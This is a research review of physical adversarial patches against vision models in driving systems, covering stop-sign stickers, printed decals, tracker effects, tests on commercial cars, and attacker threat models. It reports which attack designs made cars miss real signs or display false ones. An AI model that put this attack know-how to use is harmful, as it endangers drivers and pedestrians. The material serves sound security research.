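A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each tile's list using the lists from all the others, weighted by what the tiles contain. A single tile can therefore influence all the others long before any final average, so the grid example does not describe this process well.

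Early studies concluded that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks because they combine information from the whole picture instead of relying on local features. *Patch-Fool* (2022) disputes this, arguing that those studies used existing attacks, which did not exploit the links between image tiles. The evidence on patches is mostly unfavourable to transformers. *PatchCensor* (2021) cites a finding by Gu and colleagues that transformers are significantly more vulnerable to adversarial patches than convolutional networks, even though they cope well when something merely covers part of the image.

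However, those patches had to line up exactly with the tiles, and a shift of a single pixel could sharply reduce their success, according to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023). Someone who sticks a patch on a wall can't control its position in a camera image that precisely. The patches' success is therefore better evidence of the worst case on screen than of what stickers can do, unless an attacker also optimises over positions, as Brown and colleagues did.

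A poorly optimised attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In a recent comparison, Shrestha and colleagues attacked two segmentation models that differed mainly in their first stage: one used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and the other used Swin, a transformer. At first the attack succeeded on 12.5% of vehicles with ConvNeXt and 0.5% with Swin, the latter hardly better than an unoptimised decal. Swin appeared immune because the optimisation had failed to converge. After they fixed it, the rates were 16.2% and 5.9%. Swin still did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because there was only one run per model.

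### What printing and photographing change

The first obstacle for a printed pattern is that printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scanned colours with the ones they requested. On average, the printed colours were about 46% less vivid.

Attackers commonly allow for a printer's limited colours with a non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues introduced in their work on adversarial spectacle frames. For each colour in the patch, the score multiplies its distances from every colour in a printable set. A colour in the set contributes zero, and one far from all of them contributes a lot. Because the set is usually generic, Shrestha and colleagues instead used the colours they had measured from their own printer. The effect of restricting the patch to these colours depended on the model,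 although researchers generally assume that such a restriction weakens a patch. In simulation, it raised the attack's success on three of six ordinary segmentation models, and lowered it on two of four object detectors and on a segmentation model that takes its class names as text. A printer's limited colour range is therefore a smaller obstacle than it may seem, at least when the attacker knows the printer.

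Distance matters more. In the simulated aerial views, the pattern was 256 dots wide, but at a typical height the decal took up only about 36 pixels of the camera image, so the fine detail merged. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded on 69.1% of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres up and on 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. Angle also matters, because a flat patch looks narrower from the side. The success rate fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day made less difference, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

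Photographs of a real printed patch also show its effect weakening with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames from a phone and measured the detector's average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack.

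The camera's software also changes the picture before any model receives it. It corrects the colour balance, removes noise and usually compresses the picture, and manufacturers do this differently. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites work from 2024 which found that differences between cameras can strongly affect how reliably a patch works.

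An attacker can try to prepare for more of these conditions by adding them to the average. Woo and Lee added simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of brightness while optimising patches against a vehicle detector. They conclude that this did not help, because the patches then lowered the detector's confidence by less. For strips laid around a car, the average reduction fell from 85.5% to 79.4%. But by another measure, the detector's average precision, the weather training made the attack stronger. Strips trained with simulated weather cut the precision to 4.9%, compared with 7.5% for strips trained without it.

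### The stop-sign stickers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues set out to make a printed attack that would work when seen from a moving car. They averaged over real photographs of a stop sign from different distances and angles, and over artificially altered versions of those photographs, because artificial changes alone may miss physical effects. They also confined the pattern to the surface of the sign. In one version, the pattern was a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art.

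They tested the stickers in two stages. In the lab, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 1.5 to 12 metres away. On the road, they filmed it with a phone while driving towards it from about 75 metres, at up to 32 kilometres per hour, and classified every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen speed-limit label and had correctly recognised an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

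| Attack | Classifier | Lab images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN (US signs) | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN (mostly German signs) | 80% | 87.5% |

These results showed that a printed pattern could keep working through large changes in viewpoint, while the faint changes used in earlier attacks often failed. However, the lab percentages rest on only 15 images each, and some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. For example, at 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Eykholt and colleagues also had full knowledge of both classifiers, which they had built themselves, and LISA-CNN was a small network that distinguished only 17 kinds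 of sign.

The most important limit is that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they later used looser, partly random crops of the abstract-art attack, LISA-CNN gave the chosen label 70% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 60%. The classifiers were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so careful cropping mainly helped produce the chosen label rather than another wrong one.

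### Could the stickers fool a detector?

A car's camera captures whole street scenes, so the software has to find a sign before it can read it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiments. Both detectors found the sign in every picture printed in the sticker paper. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates and considered the effect too obvious to need a statistical test.

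They offered several reasons why an attack on a classifier might not carry over:

- Cropping closely to the sign and resizing the crop removes much of the effect of distance and angle, so the attack may not have been as robust to viewpoint as it seemed.
- The classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, where a few altered pixels count for a lot. Each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64.
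- Detectors place their boxes inaccurately, so a pattern would have to work wherever it fell within the box.
- A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which the cropping had removed.

These are good reasons to doubt that the success rates applied to cars. But the experiment was limited as a test of what an attacker could do, because Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, not for either detector. The stickers' failure therefore did not show whether stickers designed for YOLO would also fail. In earlier work, Lu and colleagues had found it difficult to build a stop sign that fooled a detector. They did not claim that detectors were immune, only that there was no evidence of a physical object that could fool one.

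Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues supplied that evidence within weeks, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). They designed new stickers to fool YOLO's second version and attached them to a real stop sign. In their video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which in a moving car would probably be too late to brake safely. The stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames, although they were not designed for it. Eykholt and colleagues agreed that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, and had to simulate a wider range of conditions, including the sign's position in the scene.

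The note gives no success rates, so it proves that such stickers can exist but not how reliable they are. *AdvScene* lists the attacks that followed, including ShapeShifter, which targeted Faster R-CNN, and printed patches and clothing that hide people from detectors. Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the first stickers but mistaken in doubting whether any could work. Neither side tested what a vehicle would do with the detector's output, though later tests on commercial cars have examined this.

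### How much success print now costs

Three recent studies compare attacks on screen and in print. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked traffic-sign classifiers with a narrow coloured ring around the sign's edge. The ring leaves the number or arrow visible and is harder for drivers to notice. They printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. Their results for the printed versions come from video of three cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. Shrestha and colleagues stuck a decal on two toy cars and scaled the distances to match the view from a drone.

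| Attack | Measure | On screen | In print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on signs (Ji and colleagues) | Attacks that succeed | Up to 84.1% | 78.3% |
| Patch on car roof (Woo and Lee) | Drop in detector's confidence | 72.6% | 65.7–80.3% in a side street; 25.4–79.2% in a car park |
| Strips around car (Woo and Lee) | Drop in detector's confidence | 85.5% | 25.2% and 57.1% in a side street |
| Decal on vehicle (Shrestha and colleagues) | Attacks that succeed | 12.1% | 0 of 21 |

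These results don't give a single figure for how much printing reduces a patch's success rate. The two rates in the first row differ by only six percentage points, but they describe different sets of images. The on-screen rate covers all 265 test signs, whereas Ji and colleagues printed samples chosen for their strong performance. If all of those samples worked on screen, printing reduced their success rate by about 22 percentage points. The test was also fairly easy because the distances were short. Success fell with distance even over this range, and a sign that fills the width of an A4 page looks about as large at 1.5 metres as a full-size stop sign does at 5.4 metres.

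Switching to a different model lowered the attack's success rate more than printing did. The same printed signs, designed for GTSRB-CNN, fooled three other classifiers only 43.3 to 51.7% of the time. An outsider attacking a product without knowing its model would face both reductions.

Woo and Lee's results suggest that how much effectiveness a patch loses in print depends on where it is placed. The strips were the stronger attack on screen, where a computer places them perfectly, but the roof patch was stronger in print. They argue that strips on the ground work by changing the car's surroundings, so small placement errors or changes of viewpoint disturb them, while a roof patch keeps its position on the car. This is plausible, but the table of printed results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so the measurements may come from that earlier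 study and from different patches, which would make the comparison less direct.

The last row looks like a complete failure in print, but the sample is too small to show one. With no successes in 21 attempts, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%. Even if printing cost nothing, an attack with that rate would fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The only printed success came from a closer photograph, outside the range of heights in the simulation. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, to settle the matter.

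Other work reports that patches lose little effectiveness when printed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes consistently high success rates for patches printed and placed in real scenes. A good attack can still work after printing under some conditions. How often it does depends on distance, placement and the model, and researchers have not yet measured these effects on a common scale.

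An ordinary sticker would also produce some of what these studies count as success. In Woo and Lee's on-screen tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6.0%. Shrestha and colleagues compared each attack with an unoptimised decal of the same size, and found that the unoptimised decal accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors. Without such a control, a printed test can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the car.

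## From misread frames to failures of a whole driving system

A car's camera captures 20 or 30 frames a second, and a mistake in one of them rarely matters by itself. The detector lists the objects in each frame. A tracker links these detections over time into one track per object, a planner uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. A patch changes what the car does only if its effect persists through all of these steps.

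For years, studies of stop-sign attacks tested only the detector, and *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, found that none had tested a whole driving system. The survey used a simulation platform called PASS to measure how often the car stops, how often it crosses the stop line, and by how far.

### What a tracker absorbs

Engineers build trackers to tolerate detector errors. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual rule, in which the tracker creates a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames and deletes the track after R consecutive frames without a match. At the recommended settings for a camera with 30 frames a second, H = 6 and R = 60, a false detection must last 0.2 seconds to create a track, and a miss must last 2 seconds to delete one.

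A hiding attack must succeed in 60 consecutive frames to remove a stop sign's existing track. If it succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of doing so is p⁶⁰, which is 0.2% for p = 0.9 and 30% for p = 0.98. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack needs a success rate above 98%, which none had reached at the time. The calculation is only a guide, because neighbouring frames look alike and failures tend to cluster. The attack is easier if the patch works from the moment the sign comes into range, because there is then no track to remove.

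Jia and colleagues also exploited the tracker, which estimates each object's velocity from successive boxes to predict its next position. A patch on a parked car removes the true box and creates a false one slightly nearer the middle of the road. The tracker matches the false box to the parked car and computes a velocity towards the lane. Once the attack ends, the true box is too far from the predicted position to match, so the false track can last for two seconds. On 20 recorded driving clips, attacking three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while attacks that only removed boxes worked at most 25% of the time.

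A car that seems to cut in for two seconds could make the driving system brake sharply. The reverse attack, which shifts the car in front out of the lane, is less alarming because it leaves that car without a track for only 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 30 mph covers 2.7 metres. Jia and colleagues fitted the pattern to each recorded frame digitally, whereas a printed patch would have to produce an accurately placed false box from a moving viewpoint.

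### The frames that count

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, traced the effect of hiding attacks from detection to braking. They printed full-size stop signs using three published methods: RP2 (which produced the 2017 stop-sign stickers), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They filmed the signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each of four detectors found them. They then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller.

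The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign about 45% of the time on average, and 71.2% at most, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The misses came at distances where they did not prevent the car from braking in time. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop, which is 15 metres at 30 mph with hard braking at 6 m/s². Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector YOLO v3 still found the SIB version in 90.4% of frames, so the system was already tracking the sign before the last point at which the car could brake in time.

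Much of the 71.2% did not come from the attack. Five of the nine distance ranges in that average were beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 missed even the clean sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers had an effect only within 10 metres, which is too late to matter for a car travelling at 30 mph.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to suit the car. They optimised only for distances at which a detection still affects the outcome, from the farthest point where the detector can find a clean sign down to the braking distance. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes, because earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the time the sign spends near any given size is proportional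 to 1/s², so the sign is small in most frames. The table covers speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Frames missed: original | Frames missed: redesigned | Stop line crossed: original | Stop line crossed: redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% |
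| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10%, after a further change |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 100% |

The average share of missed frames is thus a poor predictor of what the car will do. The original RP2 attack hid the sign in more frames than the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5, but caused no violations.

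The zero results for the original attacks also depend on hard braking. At 35 mph, a car that brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20. With this gentler braking, the original FTE attack made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The zero results also don't extend to pedestrians. An existing adversarial T-shirt, unchanged, led to collisions with its wearer in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned shirt raised this to 82%.

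### Four commercial cars

Simulations use open research software, whereas the software in cars on sale is secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) therefore tested four recent car models, labelled C1 to C4, from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, giving five pairs of car and sign.

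They tried the same three methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, as black-box transfer attacks. They designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which makes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations, and drove past each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and as it passes a speed limit sign.

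Two combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they tested their attacks on a model the attacks were not designed on. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from C2, one using RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB designed on YOLO v5. Published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would succeed. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, while FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and never worked on any car.

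Poor reproduction of the attacks is an unlikely explanation. The original code was not public, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt all three methods. Tested in the original way, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates. Their version of SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the published 60.5%.

The test conditions were narrow, with all runs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each combination was also tested only three times, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. After three failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after three successes, it could be as low as 37%. The 90 runs together are stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general, but they involved only four vehicles and a dozen attacked signs.

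Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is too generous, because the figure includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth.

### Spatial memorization

While looking for the reason, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some cars store a sign's type and position until they have driven past it, which they call spatial memorization. To test for it, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past where the sign had been.

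C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car went by, and C2 displayed the stop sign until the car had passed the spot. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds. C1 did not retain the sign, even after 20 seconds.

Storing signs this way is useful because a truck may block the view of a sign that still applies. It also means that a hiding attack must work throughout the approach, since it fails if the car detects the sign for long enough to store it. An appearing attack only has to work until the car stores the false sign.

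However, spatial memorization cannot fully explain the low success rate. C1 resisted every attack without it, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, had it. The definition of success may have helped C1, because an attack counts as failed if the stop sign appears on the display at any point before the car passes it. Even a car without this memory therefore has many chances to detect the sign.

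### Scoring a whole approach

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate without a car. Suppose the detector can find a clean sign from distance d, the car travels at speed v, and it needs to detect a sign for time t in order to store it. The approach then contains

m = d / (v·t)

stretches of road, each long enough to store the sign. If a hiding attack succeeds with probability f in each stretch, it succeeds in all of them with probability fᵐ. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

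Success rates vary with distance, and researchers usually measure them in n equal segments, with rates f₁ to fₙ. Each segment contains m/n of the stretches, which gives the general formulas:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the score for hiding attacks and SysAA the score for appearing attacks. Π means the product over all n segments.

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) covers 6.7 metres in a memory time of 0.5 seconds, so m is about 4.5 for a detection distance of 30 metres. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames at every distance scores 0.9^4.5, or about 62%. An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 20% of frames scores 1 − 0.8^4.5, or about 63%. To score 90%, the hiding attack would have to work in about 98% of frames and the appearing attack in about 40%.

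When their success rates are equal, an appearing attack never scores lower than a hiding attack, because it has to work in only one stretch, while a hiding attack has to work in all of them. At f = 0.5 and m = 5, the appearing attack scores 96.9% and the hiding attack 3.1%.

Speed also makes a large difference. At 5 mph, the same 30 metres contain about 27 stretches, and the attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames scores only 6%. If the formula is right, the rooftop tests were unusually hard for hiding attacks on the three cars with spatial memorization, and faster driving could have produced more successes.

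Wang, Xie and colleagues used the new measure to re-score printed stop-sign attacks. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Target | Average success per frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | Known model | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | Known model | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | Known model | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2 | Six unfamiliar models | 42.6% | 14.5% |
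| SIB | Six unfamiliar models | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | Six unfamiliar models | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A low success rate in one distance range can greatly reduce an attack's overall score. FTE hid the sign from its known model in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. RP2's 56.8% has the same flaw as the earlier 71.2%, because its rates match those in the 2023 study to the decimal and so include distances at which the detector missed even clean signs. SysHA largely avoids this problem, since multiplying by a rate of 100% doesn't change the score.

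The appearing attack from the SIB paper showed the opposite pattern. On the known model, it worked in only about a third as many frames as SIB's hiding attack but scored 87.6%. It scored 64.2% on unfamiliar models. A refinement meant to make false signs work at more distances raised the success rate per frame from under 70% to over 80%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

These scores are rough estimates. The experiment showed that one second is enough to store a sign, but did not establish the minimum time. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 about 15% if storing takes a full second and about 2% if it takes half a second. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but the same sticker in the same light will tend to work or fail in all of them. This would raise the true figure for hiding attacks and lower it for appearing attacks. The cars' results, always three successes or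 none, fit that pattern.

### Altered speed limits and false signs

Two other tests on commercial cars used different kinds of attack and had much higher success rates. In the earlier test, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman tried to make a car misread speed limits (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*). They covered the whole sign with grey shading that resembled wear or sun damage. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed the signs using their own classifiers.

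They expected few signs to work, so they tested about 1,500 candidates before printing. They showed the candidates on a television screen, filmed them from several angles, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier more than 90% of the time. They then chose the final set from these by hand. On a test track in the Negev desert, they drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h and read the car's output from its internal data network.

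The car either read the sign correctly, reported the attacker's chosen limit, showed no reaction, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted the chosen limit and the temporary loss of recognition as successes. About 40% of the printed signs succeeded, nearly all of them consistently from lap to lap. The researchers counted "no reaction" as a failure, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

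Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on cars from two leading brands. They used an image generator to design pictures that a detector reports as a traffic sign but most people do not recognise as one. Of the people they asked, 21% saw a real stop sign in the pictures, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. The method works because people rely mainly on the lettering. Without lettering, people recognised a generated stop sign 19% of the time, while the detector still reported one 82% of the time.

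Ma and colleagues put the pictures in front of the car or to one side and made ten runs for each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist.

| Test | Cars | What the attacker changed | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | 1 | The whole surface of selected speed limit signs | Chosen wrong limit, or a frozen system | About 40% of signs |
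| Wang, Xie and colleagues | 4 | Stickers on stop and speed limit signs | Real sign not displayed | 6.67% of runs |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 | A separate picture near the road | False sign displayed | 97% of runs |

The results fit the prediction that appearing attacks are easier but do not prove it, because the cars and design methods also differed. The two recent studies share two authors, and Ma and colleagues followed the earlier advice to clear the car's memory between runs. Leftover signs are therefore unlikely to explain the 97%.

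A car that displays a false sign won't necessarily stop for it. Ma and colleagues also tested fake stop signs in simulation, running each attack ten times. DiffSign made the car stop every time, and the older SIB attack never did. In outdoor tests with YOLO v3, SIB worked only within about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from as far as 30. SIB scores high on SysAA because the metric counts a single moment of success at any distance, even if it comes too late for the car to react.

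### From a wrong sign to a wrong action

Other sensors can do little to correct a misread sign. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that only a camera can read a sign, so laser scanners cannot make up for the error. A map could, but Wang, Xie and colleagues looked at the manuals and websites of the 13 brands they knew to offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system combines data sources.

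However, other sensors can prevent some of the consequences. In a motoring press report, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) says that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That is plausible for a car with a full set of sensors, but Ismail cites no test of it. With a driver-assistance system that only displays signs, the driver decides how to respond.

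Ordinary control software can also override an image model's error. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used patches in the driving simulator CARLA to attack three complete driving programs from a public competition. The attacker knew the image model in each program but not the rest of the software. Two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, predict a series of points for the car to follow. If these points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, the program steers towards the target instead. A patch could therefore cause a wrong steering prediction that the car never carried out.

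Attacks that made the car stop often carried over from one program to another, while steering attacks needed more tailoring to each. A likely reason is that a GPS rule can detect a wrong direction but not an unnecessary stop. The same problem limits safety monitors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes monitors that reject plans which leave the road, break the speed limit or come too close to a collision, and a needless stop does none of these. According to the survey, emergency braking that triggers too often also risks rear-end crashes.

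Steering attacks can still succeed where no such rule applies. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could have reacted.

Even an attack that aims only to stop the car has to last for more than a moment. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. The picture made the car stop when it replaced a real stop sign. On one pedestrian's shirt it was too small, and the car did not stop in any of ten runs. The car also did not stop when two pedestrians stood still, each wearing half of a larger picture. When the two walked at about the car's speed and stayed in view, the car stopped in up to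 half of the runs. This attack needs a slow car and careful alignment with its camera, so the result is better evidence that persistence matters than that the attack is a practical threat.

Some newer planners use one network to turn sensor data into a planned path, without a separate tracker to absorb errors. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four of them, using recorded drives. On one drive, an optimised patch raised the collision rate of the planner DiffusionDrive from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a random pattern did not change the collision rate of any planner. Over a larger set of drives, the share of DiffusionDrive's plans that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, but the share for another planner, GTRS-Dense, hardly changed. Recorded drives can show that a patch worsens the plan, but not whether the car would recover in the next few frames, when it would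 see the patch from a new position.

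## Who would use a patch, and when an easier attack exists

The driving tests measure what a patch can do, but whether anyone would use one depends on what easier attacks are available. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most papers on defences study attackers that no real system faces, because real attackers would have simpler options. It mainly criticised work on faint changes to every pixel, but much of the criticism applies to patches too.

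### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit to the model.

| Freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that nobody could tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
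| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They could not find a product for which the first row was realistic, although well over fifty defence papers had assumed something close to it. Pirates who stream boxing matches, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with the result.

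Gilmer and colleagues compare the patch to a content-preserving change, since the rest of the picture stays recognisable. But someone attacking a stop sign does not have to leave it readable or keep the change within a small square. They can cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and would be "100% successful" at any distance, angle or light level, whereas the published sticker attacks rarely hid signs from commercial cars.

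Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack one they should have. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers must build cars that stay safe when a stop sign is missing. Such a car would be protected against any attack that hides a stop sign.

They apply the same reasoning to other popular examples. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good prosthetic mask fools both the guard and the software, while adversarial spectacles fool only the software. If a driver makes a traffic camera misread a number plate, a person will review the photograph, so they expect drivers to prefer a spray or cover that also stops the reviewer from reading the plate.

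### What a defence has to earn

An attacker can also change nothing and wait for an ordinary input that the model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and any defence that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier. A defence therefore has to earn back what it costs. Suppose it loses c percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gains g points on attacked ones, and that attackers supply a share q of all inputs. It reduces the total number of errors only if

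q > c / (c + g)

With c = 2 and g = 50, attackers would have to supply more than 3.8% of the images for the defence to reduce total errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite a real case, involving faint changes rather than patches, in which the threshold was 7.1%. Hardly any road has that many altered signs. But if an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, g is multiplied by 100 and the 3.8% threshold falls to 0.04%, or one image in 2,500. Patch defences for cars are therefore worthwhile only if they barely reduce clean accuracy or if attacks would be unusually harmful.

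### Does a patch offer anything that a fallen sign does not?

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly dissented. He wrote that it also matters for security whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and occur across many models. Those who take patches seriously make several claims of this kind, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Anybody can copy a patch once somebody has designed it, but a published pattern may stop working. Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of looks meant to defeat face detection, in 2010, and he now warns that they no longer work, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. Defenders can also train their systems on a published pattern. Crude methods spread just as easily as patches. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, describes joking how-to videos on sawing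 quietly through a metal pole.

Another argument for patches is that one patch can affect every vehicle that runs the same model. The results on commercial cars are compatible with this, since an attack on a given car worked either every time or never, but the researchers tested only one vehicle of each car model. The argument is weak at a single junction anyway, because a missing sign affects cars of every make and human drivers too. A patch would suit someone who wanted to harm only one manufacturer's cars. The argument is stronger for surveillance, where one company may supply thousands of police forces and anyone who passes a camera could exploit a weakness in its detector.

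The claim that people may not realise what a patch is for has better support. The next driver can see a sign lying on the ground and report it, but a few stickers look like vandalism, and fluorescent ink is invisible until the attacker switches on a lamp. The published road tests did not measure how long a sign with stickers or ink on it would stay in place.

Patches can also make a system detect objects that are not there, which knocking over a sign cannot do. The pictures that Ma and colleagues designed did this reliably on two commercial cars. An attacker could instead put up an ordinary copy of a sign, and Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. But most people do not recognise the designed pictures as signs, which makes them the best answer to Gilmer and colleagues. That answer still lacks an attacker with a reason to use them.

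### What attackers of real systems do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry but could not identify anyone who computes gradients to attack real systems, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that looks for break-ins in network traffic. The most practical attacks on such software are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it.

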